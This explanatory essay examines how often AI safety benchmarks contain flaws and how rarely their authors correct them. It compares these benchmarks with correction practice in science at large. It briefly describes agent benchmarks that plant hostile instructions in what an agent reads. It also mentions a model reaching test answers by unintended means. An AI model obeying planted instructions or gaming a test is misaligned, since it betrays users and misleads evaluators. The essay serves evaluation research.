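# Why authors of AI safety evaluations rarely correct their own published flaws, and what would change that

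## What counts as a flaw in a safety evaluation, and what counts as correcting it?

An AI safety evaluation is a test, or a report of tests, meant to show how dangerous an AI system is or how it behaves where harm is possible. Some evaluations measure dangerous abilities, such as whether a system could help someone build a biological weapon. Others measure behavior, such as whether a chatbot writes hate speech on request or whether an email assistant obeys a malicious instruction hidden in a message. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) points out that the European Union's AI Act relies on such tests to identify general-purpose models that carry systemic risk.

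Authors often learn of a mistake in a test only after publication. They can then publish a correction, change the work without telling anyone, or leave it alone. Researchers have studied that choice for years in science at large but very little in AI safety evaluation, so most of the terms for describing corrections come from scientific journals.

### How an evaluation works and where it appears

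Many safety evaluations are benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. The tester gives the system each task, a grader labels each response as right, wrong, harmful or safe, and a formula turns those labels into a score. The grader may be a person, a simple program or another AI model.

Four tests of AI agents (systems that act through software tools) show the range of safety evaluations. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran all four on up to 22 models in *Safety, or Just Capability?* R-Judge gives a model records of what agents did and asks which are unsafe. InjecAgent and AgentDojo plant hostile instructions in the material an agent reads. InjecAgent uses fixed rules to decide whether the agent obeyed, while AgentDojo checks the state of the simulated environment afterwards. AgentHarm asks an agent to carry out harmful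 multi-step tasks, and another AI model grades how much of each task the agent completed.

A single evaluation usually appears in several places. Its authors describe it in a preprint, a paper posted online before or without peer review, and often again in conference proceedings. They put the tasks and grading code in a public repository, where anyone can copy them. There may also be a leaderboard, a web page that ranks AI systems by score. Outside evaluators publish reports on particular systems, and a company that releases a model may issue a system card, a long document about its own tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model Claude Opus 4.8, for instance, covers chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research and misalignment. A mistake in the grading code can therefore spread to the paper, the leaderboard and other companies' reports, and correcting it in one place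 does not correct it in the others.

Much safety testing is never made public. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five developers of safety benchmarks for *Between Rigor and Reality*. Those working in industry described internal systems built on user logs, user feedback and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. Outsiders cannot see these tests, so they cannot find or correct mistakes in them.

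### Kinds of flaw

Here, a flaw means a mistake that was present at publication, whether in the tasks, the grader, the test environment, the analysis or the stated conclusion.

The simplest flaw is a wrong answer key. *Just Ask Jev* (2026), which presents a program for detecting AI misbehaviour, includes an audit of the labels in 24 benchmarks. One set of labels recorded whether a model had followed an instruction planted by an attacker. In 83 of the 89 responses labelled as not following it, the model had followed the instruction but got the attacker's task wrong, and so was counted as resisting.

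A grader can also be faulty even when every task is sound. VLA-Arena is a benchmark for AI models that control robots in simulation, and its grader adds penalty points when, among other things, an object falls over. Jiang (2026), in *Rewarding Success as Risk*, tested the grader with a robot that never moved. The grader still reported a fall in 87% of the trials with teapots and in all 1,950 trials with a group of stationary objects. It compared each object with an incorrect record of its starting position. In some scenes the software had rearranged the objects after storing the record, and in others the stored height was about 7 centimetres too high. Because the grader penalised falls only when the robot completed its task, more capable models looked more dangerous.

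Test environments can also be broken. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit that flagged major problems in about a quarter of the tasks examined. It gives the example of a task that tells an agent to inspect a project's history with the tool git, in a container (a sealed software environment) where git isn't installed, so an agent that follows the prescribed method must fail. In an ordinary test this fault understates the agent's skill, which is unfair to its developer, but in a test of dangerous abilities it makes a system look harmless. For this reason, *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) advises testers who see a score of 0% over many trials to suspect the task or the grader before concluding that the model is incapable.

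Statistical errors include arithmetic mistakes and conclusions that a summary number cannot support. R-Judge reports F1, which combines precision (the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are correct) with recall (the share of unsafe records that the model catches). A program that always answers "unsafe" has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to *p*, the share of records that really are unsafe, so its F1 is 2*p*/(1 + *p*). In R-Judge *p* is 0.527, so this program scores 0.690 without reading any records. Wang, Han and colleagues found that five of 21 real models scored lower, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some degree. The scores were calculated correctly, and statisticians have long known this property of F1. The mistake occurs when someone uses the scores to rank how well models recognise danger.

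Finally, a test may not measure what it is named for. Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with a user who is mistaken, and one test of it counted a model's wrong answers to trivia questions as sycophantic. But *Just Ask Jev* found that the small model tested, Qwen3.5-2B, got 44 of 50 such questions wrong even when no user had offered an opinion, so most of its wrong answers showed ignorance rather than sycophancy.

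Complaints of this last sort overlap with honest disagreement about what safety means. A developer of a mental-health benchmark told Li and colleagues that even clinical psychiatrists struggle to agree on what counts as harm, and another interviewee considered such disagreement part of the subject, not a defect in the data. It seems right to call something a flaw only if the authors got a fact wrong. That would include a label recording that a model refused when it complied, but not a disputed definition of harm.

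### A worked example

Suppose a test sends 1,000 harmful requests to a model and the model complies with 200, a true compliance rate of 20%. The grader misses 30% of the harmful answers, perhaps because it searches for certain phrases and those answers use different ones. It counts only 140, so the reported rate is 14%. A rival model, scored correctly, has a rate of 16%, and readers wrongly conclude that the first model is safer.

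If a grader raises no false alarms, the reported rate is the true rate multiplied by one minus the share missed. Here the order of the two models flips if the grader misses more than 20% of the first model's harmful answers, because 20% × 0.8 is 16%, the rival's rate. If the same grader had scored the rival and missed 30% there as well, the rival would have come out at 11.2%. Both figures would be too low, but the order would be right. It takes uneven error to reverse a ranking, and this easily arises when scores come from different versions of a grader, or when a grader handles one model's style better than another's.

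The usual statistical safeguards do not help. A 95% confidence interval around the reported 14% runs from roughly 12% to 16%, which excludes the true value, and sending ten times as many requests would only narrow the interval around the wrong number. False alarms can even hide the problem. If the grader also marked 60 of the 800 harmless answers as harmful, the reported rate would match the true 20% exactly, even though 120 verdicts were wrong.

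VLA-Arena is a real example. Jiang scored the same recordings of 1,100 runs by two robot-control models, π0 and SmolVLA, with both the old grader and its replacement. With the old grader, π0 had a worse safety cost than SmolVLA (6.4 against 3.9), but with the new one, SmolVLA's was worse (15.3 against 1.1). Jiang does not accept the new order as a safety ranking either, because the new grader's penalties fall mostly on failed runs, and SmolVLA fails more often.

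### Flaws and drift

Drift occurs when a test that was sound when it appeared loses its validity because the world, the software or the AI systems have changed. Li and colleagues give the example of hate speech, whose targets and vocabulary shift, so a fixed collection of hateful messages gradually stops resembling what people post. Test questions also leak into the data companies use to train new models, and a good score may then reflect memorization.

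Journals make much the same distinction. According to ICMJE's *Corrections and Version Control*, guidance from an international committee of medical journal editors, corrections are for errors of fact "that should have been recognized at the time of publication", and evolving science does not count as error. The VLA-Arena fault was in all 14 versions of the older code that Jiang examined, so it was a flaw from the start, regardless of when anyone noticed it. A container released without git is also flawed, but if it worked until a later software update broke it, the problem is drift.

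Authors whose test has drifted made no mistake and have nothing to retract, but they need to update the test or announce its retirement. Software libraries use version numbers and deprecation notices for this, and Li and colleagues observe that benchmarks have no equivalent.

### Forms of correction

The authors of the report on the 1,000 requests, on finding the fault in their grader, could respond in several ways.

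They could publish an erratum, a notice stating that the rate is 20% and not 14%, that the comparison with the rival therefore reverses, and that the rest of the report stands. Some publishers reserve the word for their own mistakes. Cambridge University Press' *Corrections, retractions and removals*, for example, calls a notice of an author's error a corrigendum. Here "erratum" covers both. They could also issue a new version with the right figures. *Requesting Corrections* (2025), the guide of a large archive of computational linguistics papers, explains that readers need to read an erratum alongside the original, while a revision replaces the original and typically does not highlight its errors. A reader of the new version may therefore never learn that the ranking changed.

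If the authors suspected the grader but had not finished checking it, they could add a warning label so that readers would be careful in the meantime. Journals do this with an expression of concern. According to Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*, the Committee on Publication Ethics says an editor should issue one when concerns are substantial and credible but the information does not yet show whether a correction or a retraction is needed.

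Self-retraction goes further, since the authors ask for the whole work to be withdrawn. For an honest error that overturns a conclusion, ICMJE also allows retraction with republication, in which a corrected paper replaces the old one after a new review. That would fit the invented report fairly well. In a loss-of-confidence statement, which is less formal, the authors say publicly that they no longer believe their finding but leave the paper in place. The closest preprint-server rule, in bioRxiv's *Preprint withdrawals* (2023), covers authors who "can no longer stand by their previous conclusions", but the preprint is then withdrawn.

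Or they could change 14 to 20 on the website and tell nobody. In *Stealth corrections are still a threat to scientific integrity*, Aquarius, Schoeters and colleagues (2026) call an unannounced change to a published article a "stealth correction". The edit corrects the number, but it doesn't alert people who have already relied on the old one, and it destroys the evidence that they had reason to rely on it.

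### What each form of publication supports

| Where the evaluation appears | Available forms of correction | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Journal | Erratum, new version, expression of concern, retraction | Some publishers still make silent edits |
| Conference proceedings | From all of these to none, depending on the publisher | Authors may have nowhere to send a correction |
| Preprint server | New version, withdrawal with a public reason | A new version need not explain the error |
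| Code repository | New release, change log, warning on the front page | No common rules; copies keep the old code |
| Leaderboard | Re-scoring, note beside the affected entries | Old scores can outlive the repair |
| Evaluator's report or system card | Reissued document, change log | The issuer alone decides |

A loss-of-confidence statement has no fixed place in any of these, so authors have to find one for themselves.

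Journals have the fullest procedures for corrections. ICMJE asks for a notice that details the changes, a dated new version, an archive of earlier versions, and a prominent note on each earlier version saying that a newer one exists. Journals fall short of this in practice. The stealth-correction team found 131 silent edits across various publishers and fields, according to Radboud University, where one of the team's researchers works.

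Machine-learning research appears mainly at conferences, where correction is harder. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) write in *Position* that the largest conferences generally have no editorial board that could remove a flawed paper and no way to attach an erratum, and that voluntary withdrawal after acceptance is "culturally abnormal". They acknowledge that some of their observations rest on anecdote and personal experience, but Haroz (2020) documents a supporting case in *IEEE's refusal to issue corrections*. He and a co-author asked the engineering publisher IEEE to fix two small mistakes in a conference paper, one of them a set of misplaced decimal points. IEEE replied that there was "no mechanism for publishing corrections" and suggested submitting corrected work elsewhere, although its own rules require substantial new material in such a paper.

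Other conferences do better. The computational linguistics archive accepts errata, revisions and retractions, and links them to the original. PMLR's *Frequently Asked Questions* lets authors in this series of machine-learning proceedings correct a paper with the volume editor's permission. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* requires authors at one of the largest conferences to report significant errors, but only those they discover before the final version appears. Correction procedures are therefore patchy and depend heavily on where a paper was accepted.

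Preprints are easier to correct. On arXiv, the main preprint server in computer science, any change to an announced paper creates a new version, and the old versions stay public. Its guide *To replace an article* tells authors to give some reason for the change, though "typos corrected" is enough. Under *Withdrawing an article*, the latest version of a withdrawn paper displays a reason, and the earlier text remains available. Rao, Young and colleagues (2024) collected more than 14,000 such withdrawals, for reasons ranging from critical errors to breaches of policy, so a withdrawal is not always an admission of a mistake.

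Code repositories record every change, but recording a change does not notify users of it. In July 2026, VLA-Arena's maintainers replaced the faulty grader under the label "Bug fix (non-breaking change)" and did not document the changes to its scoring rules. The new code was public, but users who trusted the label had no reason to read it. Jiang found that 26 of the leaderboard's 30 entries were consistent with the old grader and that nobody had re-scored them. The packaged version of the software still installed the old grader, as did 14 of 18 public copies of the repository.

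Companies set their own rules for system cards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 opens with a dated change log, which includes a change from 70.7% to 70.6% on a general test of understanding. Anthropic also lowered the score on BrowseComp, a test of web research, from 83.97% to 83.73%, explaining that an improved check had caught three more answers reached by unintended means. These entries are proper errata, since they give the old figure, the new figure and, for BrowseComp, the reason. But both are tiny changes to capability scores, and the company was free to leave them out.

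## How often are safety evaluations flawed, and how often do their authors fix them?

The most direct evidence on whether developers maintain their safety benchmarks comes from the Carnegie Mellon University interviews. Li and colleagues asked five developers what they had done with their benchmarks since publication. One updated his regularly, while the other four had never updated theirs and had no plans to.

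The researchers recruited the five through professional contacts and social media, and spoke to each for about an hour between November 2025 and January 2026. Four worked in industry at the time and one in academia. Their work covered mental health, bias, toxicity, well-being, pluralism and evaluation methods.

Developers who had stopped work on their benchmarks blamed weak incentives and the time and money required. One had meant to improve his benchmark of bias and toxicity. He had put it on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, and presented it at a conference. He never learned whether anyone had adopted it, so he saw little reason to continue. The mental-health developer said an update would need new data, which is hard to get in his field. The one who did make updates assumes that AI companies will soon train on any published prompt, so he estimates an expiry date for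 each dataset and treats benchmark development as a recurring cost.

These answers concern drift because the interviewers told participants they were interested in concepts whose real-world meaning changes. They gave anyone who had not met such a case an invented example, such as a new false claim about a painkiller in pregnancy that is missing from a health-misinformation benchmark. The interview guide has no question about whether a developer knew of a wrong label or a faulty grader and left it in place. A developer who never updates a benchmark may not know of any mistakes in it.

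The reasons also apply unevenly to mistakes. Correcting a wrong label seldom requires new data. But a lack of users would matter at least as much for mistakes as for drift, since users often find the mistakes.

Five people is also a very small sample, and the researchers did not draw it at random. Even if they had, four out of five would be compatible (at 95% confidence) with a true share anywhere from about 28% to 99%. Li and colleagues also warn that interviewees may want to appear competent, but that would lead them to exaggerate how well they maintain their work, so the four admissions are probably true. The study is good evidence that some developers stop maintaining a safety benchmark after publishing it, but weak evidence about how many do.

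### Reviews of how benchmarks are designed

Two large reviews found weaknesses in most of the benchmarks they covered, although few of these weaknesses are flaws in the sense used here.

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) examined 210 AI safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, coding each by hand using ideas from risk management and measurement theory. They found that 170 (81%) test only for risks their developers defined in advance, for example with a fixed list of adversarial prompts, and that 166 (79%) reduce safety mainly or entirely to a pass rate, which ignores how severe each failure is. Only 72 (34%) specify which risks they leave out. The researchers describe their counts as indicative, not precise.

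A benchmark that covers only known risks may cover them accurately, and its authors would then have nothing to correct. A reader or author who treated a good score as proof of general safety would be at fault. However, 186 of the benchmarks (89%) use a fixed dataset, which matters for maintenance because the data stays the same until somebody changes it.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) is a broader review, covering 445 benchmarks for language models. The team started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, filtered them with keywords and an AI model, and had 29 experts read the rest to make the final selection. Most of the benchmarks test capability, and only 8.1%, or about 36, concern alignment, the category closest to safety. Almost all 445 had a weakness in at least one of the areas reviewed. Of the papers that defined what they were measuring, 47.8%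 used a contested definition, and the team names "harmlessness" as a typical example from alignment. Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. When two reviewers read the same paper, their agreement was moderate (0.524, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance).

A missing error bar is not itself a mistake, but it becomes one if the authors claim that one model is safer than another when the gap could easily be noise. Bean and colleagues did not count how often that happened. They found that 42.6% of benchmarks reuse data from earlier ones, so an uncorrected mistake can pass into later benchmarks.

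Papers about benchmarks contain mistakes too. Yu and colleagues recommend estimating real-world exposure to harmful answers by multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model does not refuse by the prevalence of such requests. For violence and extremism they give a refusal rate of 0.806 and a prevalence of 0.0079, and (1 − 0.806) × 0.0079 is about 0.0015, but their table has 0.0115. For sexual content their inputs give 0.0090, but the table has 0.0012. Either the inputs or the results are wrong, and the printed inputs would rank sexual content above violence and extremism, the reverse of the table's order. The error is in an illustration and does not affect the counts of the 210 benchmarks, but it is a true flaw by the definition used here and would be easy to correct.

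### An automated audit of 168 benchmarks

Wang and colleagues, whose audit supplied the earlier example of the missing git program, used an AI agent running on Claude Opus 4.7 to look for mistakes in the individual tasks of 168 benchmarks. The benchmarks came from the release reports of leading models and from the datasets and benchmarks track at NeurIPS 2025, a large machine-learning conference. For each task, the agent inspected the instructions, the test environment and the grading code or answer key, then recorded any problem along with the file that showed it. It rated a problem as major if even a specialist could not work out from the instructions what the grader would accept, or if the grader tested for something other than what the task required.

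Safety and alignment had the highest rate of reported major problems among the nine subject areas. The agent reported major problems in 42.2% of the 3,900 tasks it read from 22 safety and alignment benchmarks, compared with 25.7% across all subjects and 13.2% in mathematics. About half of the problems in safety concerned grading. Wang and colleagues suggest that this is because safety tasks often need complicated answers, which must be graded by an AI model or against a detailed rubric.

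The 42.2% figure needs some adjustment before it can serve as an estimate of how flawed safety evaluations are, partly because the category is loose. It includes BenchmarkCards, which documents other benchmarks; BenchRisk, which rates their reliability; and PrefCleanBench, which compares ways of cleaning training data. The agent reported major problems in 338 of the 343 tasks from these three. The share for the other 19 benchmarks is about 36%.

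The agent also raises false alarms. When people checked 56 of its major findings, they judged 73% to be exactly right and 91% at least partly right. Those findings came from 12 benchmarks that matter for claims about capability. The agent may do worse on safety tasks, which can test a model with deliberately vague or misleading requests. If the 73% also held for safety tasks, the 36% would fall to roughly 26%.

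However, the agent misses some flaws. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2, a test of command-line skills, had proposed repairs, which the researchers divided into 21 separate issues. Without seeing the repairs, the agent found only 14 of these issues, even though it could also read records of earlier attempts at the tasks. In the main audit, it had only the task files.

Between a quarter and two-fifths of the tasks in this collection therefore seem to be flawed, but the share varies too much between benchmarks to apply to any one of them. The agent found major problems in 6 of 200 tasks from SAGE-Eval, which tests whether models apply known safety facts, and in 8 of 110 from OS-Harm, which tests agents that operate a computer. It found them in 176 of 200 tasks from SeCodePLT, which tests whether models write secure code.

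A flawed task doesn't always lead to a false conclusion, either. If the same bad questions lower every model's score equally, the ranking stays the same. When Wang and colleagues removed all the tasks with reported problems from five capability benchmarks, scores rose by about ten points on average and some models changed rank. They did not do the same for safety benchmarks.

### Flaws that the authors confirmed

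An auditor's claim that a test is flawed is much stronger evidence when the test's creators agree. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports such agreement for ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks that tests scientific skill, not safety. The paper's system, BenchGuard, uses an AI model to check whether a task's instructions, reference solution, grading script and environment settings are consistent with one another. It found 12 defects in ScienceAgentBench, even though the benchmark's creators and nine subject experts had already reviewed the tasks several times. The creators confirmed all 12.

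Two of the defects show how such mistakes get past reviewers. In one task, the instructions specified one data file for the agent to analyse, but the reference solution used another. A second task required a list of drugs in SMILES, a notation that writes chemical structures as strings of characters, but the grading script searched the list for ordinary names such as "Foscarnet". In both tasks, the instructions and the solution or grading script look reasonable when read separately. Tu and colleagues think people who write a task come to see their own unstated choices as obvious, which would explain why a benchmark's creators are badly placed to notice its faults.

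They also tested the system against independent experts' revisions to BIXBench, a bioinformatics benchmark. The experts had made 24 separate changes across 17 of its 50 tasks. At least one of five AI models identified exactly the same problem in 20 of the 24 cases, and the whole exercise cost less than $15. Developers can therefore afford to look for mistakes, but sorting real faults from false alarms and making repairs still take an expert's time.

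Both of these benchmarks measure capability, so BenchGuard has not shown that safety benchmarks contain as many defects. Tu and colleagues also ran a preliminary audit of ProgramBench, another capability benchmark, which tests whether AI systems can rebuild software from scratch. BenchGuard reported 114 likely problems in 45 of 200 tasks. When the researchers wrote, the maintainers had confirmed some of these problems and were still reviewing the rest, and no corrected version had appeared.

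A Stanford University team did include a safety test. In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) looked for bad questions by examining patterns in models' answers. Their method assumes that all the questions in a benchmark measure a single ability. The probability that model *i* answers question *j* correctly is σ(θ*ᵢ* − *zⱼ*), where θ*ᵢ* is the model's ability, *zⱼ* is the question's difficulty, and σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. Greater ability improves a model's chances on every question, so models that get one question right should tend to do better on the others, and no two questions should be negatively correlated. If strong models tend to fail a question that weak models pass, the answer key or the grader may be wrong.

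The team applied this test to nine benchmarks and gave a reviewer the 50 most suspicious questions from each. In the benchmark where the method worked best, 42 of the 50 (84%) had a real flaw. This percentage measures how well the method picks out flawed questions and is little help in estimating how many there are. AIR-Bench, the only safety benchmark of the nine, has 5,693 prompts, so even if all 50 of its suspicious prompts were flawed, they would make up less than 1% of the total.

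The assumption that a benchmark measures a single ability is also harder to accept for safety. A model might refuse to write hate speech but readily help with fraud, so good questions on the two subjects could correlate negatively. Truong and colleagues show mathematically that this can happen when a benchmark measures several things. A human check is therefore essential, and one of AIR-Bench's original authors did it for that benchmark.

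One faulty prompt, written in Australian slang, asks for a story about a scheming "South Asian bird tech entrepreneur", where "bird" means a woman. A safe model should avoid the ethnic stereotype. Models that missed the slang and wrote about actual birds scored better, so the benchmark rewarded misunderstanding the prompt. Other prompts were cut off partway, and the grading instructions were strict for some requests and lenient for others.

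Sanmi Koyejo, a senior member of the team, calls benchmark developers' reaction to this work "mixed" in *Squashing ‘Fantastic Bugs’* (2025), a news article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI. He says most developers accept that measurements should be more reliable, but they are often reluctant to commit to continuous improvement. This is one researcher's impression, and it mostly concerns capability benchmarks. The same developers might still fix a particular mistake if someone showed it to them, since that is a much smaller request than indefinite upkeep.

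The article wrongly reports that the researchers examined thousands of benchmarks and found one in twenty to be invalid. They examined nine, and according to a summary by the Stanford AI Lab, the 5% figure refers to questions within a single school mathematics benchmark called GSM8K. Even for GSM8K, 5% looks low, because the same summary reports 88 invalid questions out of 997, or nearly 9%.

### What a true correction rate would need

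Truong and colleagues write that most benchmarks "are rarely revised after release", which they attribute to the cost of manual review. They do not count revisions, and the other studies do not give a correction rate either.

| Study | Safety tests covered | What the researchers counted | Did the tests' authors know of the flaws? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Five developers of safety benchmarks | Developers who had updated their work | The interviews did not ask |
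| Yu and colleagues | All 210 | Weaknesses in design | Not examined |
| Bean and colleagues | About 36 of 445 | Weaknesses in design | Not examined |
| Wang and colleagues | 22 of 168, loosely defined | Tasks with problems, according to an AI agent | Known for a few capability benchmarks |
| Tu and colleagues | None | Defects in tasks | Yes, for 12 in ScienceAgentBench |
| Truong and colleagues | One of nine | Bad questions among the most suspicious 50 | Yes, for AIR-Bench, through the author who reviewed it |

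The correction rate here is the number of flaws that authors publicly corrected divided by the number they knew about. Dividing by all flaws would also count those the authors never heard about, which need a different remedy from known flaws that authors ignore. In a hypothetical set of 100 safety evaluations, 40 contain one flaw each, and the authors learn of 15 of these flaws and publicly correct 6. They have corrected 40% of the flaws they knew about but only 15% of all the flaws, and a survey of how many evaluations had ever carried a correction would report 6%. Of the 94 evaluations without a correction, 60 have no flaw, 25 have a flaw the authors don't know about, and 9 have a flaw they know about but haven't publicly corrected.

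To measure the 40%, a researcher would have to start with flaws that the authors demonstrably knew about, for example because they had replied to a bug report or confirmed an auditor's finding. Each flaw would then need the same follow-up period, perhaps a year. Otherwise, cases like ProgramBench, where the maintainers had only just heard of the problems, would count as refusals. At the end of the period, the researcher would check the paper, the code repository and any leaderboard, and record whether the authors had published a notice, made a silent edit or done nothing. The researcher would have to exclude updates that deal only with drift.

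The resulting correction rate would probably still be too high, because the denominator would leave out mistakes that an author discovers alone and tells nobody about, and staying silent is easiest in those cases.

Records of revised and withdrawn preprints, such as the arXiv withdrawals that Rao and colleagues collected, could help count corrections. But a new version may only add experiments or tidy the prose, and not every withdrawal is an admission of error, so someone would have to compare the versions of each paper against a list of its known flaws. The records also don't show how many authors knew of a mistake and did not correct it.

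Until someone does this for safety evaluations, one half of the premise has better support than the other. There is fair evidence that mistakes are common, at least in individual tasks. The claim that authors rarely correct them is plausible, but it relies on four interviewees who were talking about drift and on one researcher's impression that developers are reluctant. Some evidence also points the other way. ScienceAgentBench confirmed every defect put to it, and Tu and colleagues cite corrected scores from a 2026 paper that shares some authors with ScienceAgentBench.

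A study of about 100 known flaws, each from a different evaluation, would be enough to estimate the correction rate to within ten percentage points. The 12 defects in ScienceAgentBench cannot replace such a sample because a single team decided what to do about all of them.

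## How often do scientists correct their own published errors?

Research on science in general comes closer to a true correction rate, because several studies start with errors that authors had recognised or been told about. Errors are common. *Scientific Utopia* (Nosek and Bar-Anan, 2012) cites a check of psychology articles in which 15% wrongly called a result statistically significant or non-significant, and it describes errata and retractions as "extremely rare". As with benchmarks, the gap could mean that authors keep quiet about their errors or that they never find out about them.

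### Thirteen admissions

In 2016 the psychologist Dana Carney announced that she no longer believed in the effects of "power poses", which she had reported in an earlier paper. Her statement inspired the Loss-of-Confidence Project, which *Putting the Self in Self-Correction* (Rohrer, Tierney and colleagues, 2021) describes. The organisers invited psychologists to name one of their own published findings that they no longer believed. The doubt had to concern the paper's main result and arise mostly from problems in its theory, design or analysis, and the author had to accept responsibility. The organisers turned away people who doubted their work only because others had failed to replicate it, since they wanted the cases that are hardest to admit.

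The project's website had about 4,700 page views. The team received six statements between December 2017 and July 2018, and seven more after it posted a draft of its paper. Other researchers had cited the 13 articles 1,559 times in all.

Seven of the statements describe p-hacking, or trying several analyses and reporting the ones that come out well. Simine Vazire, whose article had 740 citations, wrote that she had run many more analyses than she reported and had picked the most striking results. Christopher Chabris wrote that, in a study of chess masters, he had tried different rules for discarding outlying trials and kept an unusual one that suited his hypothesis. Readers could hardly have learned either fact from the published articles.

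Five statements report errors of method, which are more like the flaws in AI evaluations. Julia Strand measured how quickly people responded while listening to words in noise, with or without a circle on the screen that pulsed with the speech. While trying to extend the work, she found that her program had added a delay to the timer in the condition without the circle. This made responses there look slow, so the circle seemed to make listening easier. The delay affected every response in that condition in the same way, so she could reanalyse the data. The journal published a replacement article, which reports that the circle makes listening harder, and linked the original to it.

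Ben Jones and Lisa DeBruine learned of their error from a colleague who wanted to use their public data and code in a workshop. They took a couple of days to confirm that their key effect disappeared under a better statistical model, and then asked the journal to retract the article.

Raphael Silberzahn and Eric Uhlmann reported that Germans with noble-sounding surnames were more likely to be managers. An outside analyst overturned the finding, and the three published the new result together in 2014. In January 2018, a German weekly newspaper still repeated the original claim. The journalist had missed the 2014 paper, and she printed a correction within a month.

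### How many scientists stay silent

The team also surveyed 316 scientists anonymously to find out whether the 13 were unusual. Of those surveyed, 44% (about 139 people) had lost confidence in at least one of their findings, and another 14% were unsure whether their case counted. When those who had lost confidence described the case they felt most responsible for, 56% attributed it to a mistake or poor judgement by the researchers, and 52% gave questionable research practices, such as p-hacking, as the main reason.

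Only 17% of these cases, or about 24, were on the public record. In most of them, the scientist had mentioned the problem in a later paper, a talk or a social media post that had no direct link to the original article, so the share who had corrected the article itself must be even smaller.

The others could give several reasons for their silence:

| Reason for not going public | Share |
|---|---|
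| Not sure enough of the problem | 68% |
| The finding had attracted little attention | 46% |
| Concern for co-authors' feelings | 33% |
| No suitable place to publish | 25% |
| Unsure how to communicate it | 25% |
| Worry about how others would see it | 24% |

Worry about other people's opinions surprisingly ranked last, although respondents may have preferred to say that they were uncertain. Many of those who were unsure only suspected a flaw, and some of them may have been wrong. The 17% is therefore a poor estimate of how often scientists disclose an error they have confirmed.

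The sample is another problem, and Rohrer and colleagues warn that it is not representative. They advertised the survey on Twitter, on mailing lists and in Facebook groups, several of them devoted to psychology or its methods. At least 37% of respondents worked in psychology departments, and 91% worked in Europe or the United States. People who doubted one of their own papers had more reason to answer, which would make the 44% too high. People who follow debates about research methods may also be more willing than most to admit a mistake, which would make the 17% too high.

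The survey suggests that the 13 volunteers were a small minority of those who could have come forward. About 12% of the respondents, or 38 people, had lost confidence for reasons that met the project's strict conditions, nearly three times as many as submitted statements through the open call.

### When someone else points out the error

The COMPare project tested what happens when authors can no longer claim ignorance of an error, by writing to medical journals about every misreported trial it could find. Before a clinical trial starts, researchers should register the outcomes they plan to measure, so that they cannot choose the most flattering ones afterwards. CONSORT, a widely endorsed set of reporting rules, lets them change the outcomes later if they disclose the change in the published paper.

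In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked all 67 trials that five leading journals published over six weeks in late 2015. They found undeclared discrepancies in 58 and sent the journals one letter per trial. The journals published 23 of the letters (40%). The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected all 31 of theirs, *The Lancet* printed 16 of 20 after an average of 150 days, and the *BMJ* and *Annals of Internal Medicine* put all seven of theirs online. The team reports only one formal correction, in the *BMJ*.

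Some of the editors' explanations were weak. The *New England Journal* replied that readers could compare a paper with its protocol themselves, which took the COMPare team one to seven hours per trial. It also said that it lacked space to report every planned outcome, yet the 67 papers had added an average of 5.4 unplanned outcomes each without declaring them.

Twenty author teams replied to the 23 published letters, but according to a companion paper by Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), nearly all the replies contained inaccurate or problematic statements. Some denied real discrepancies. Others pointed out how hard trials are to run, or argued that the changes did not matter because the main result was unaffected. One team regretted the project's "focus on the negative aspects of published studies".

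The COMPare team was judging replies to its own criticism, so its verdict on them deserves some caution. Part of the dispute was about whether the rules applied, since the *New England Journal* said it had never required authors to follow CONSORT. An author who rejects the rule will not see a departure from it as an error. The team's facts were sound, however, as it knew of only two mistakes in the 756 discrepancies it had listed.

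Hardwicke, Thibault and colleagues (2022), in *Post-publication critique at top-ranked journals across scientific disciplines*, found much the same pattern outside reports of medical trials. They looked at 330 leading journals in 22 fields, of which 123 (37%) did not accept critiques of published papers. From the rest they sampled 2,066 articles published in 2018. Journals had linked critiques to only 39 of these articles, with 58 critiques in total. The critiqued authors replied to 44 of them (76%), and in 41 of the replies they maintained that their conclusions stood. Two critiques led to a correction. But 45 of the 58 raised questions of interpretation, where an author may reasonably disagree, so two in 58 is not a correction rate for known errors.

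Editors at the journal *Molecular and Cellular Biology* had far more success. In *Analysis and Correction of Inappropriate Image Duplication*, Bik, Fang and colleagues (2018) checked 960 of the journal's papers from 2009 to 2016 and found inappropriately duplicated images in 59. The journal followed up each case, issuing 41 corrections and 5 retractions and taking no action on the other 13 papers. The team concluded that most of the duplications were mistakes made while preparing figures.

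This took six hours of staff time per paper on average, or roughly 350 hours for all 59. When the journal began screening accepted papers before publication, it found problems in 12 out of 83, and dealing with them took about 30 minutes each. The journal's editor-in-chief, Roger Davis, was one of the researchers, and the effort did not depend on outside complaints. According to The Scientist, nobody had flagged any of the first ten corrected or retracted papers on PubPeer, a website where anyone can comment on published research, even anonymously.

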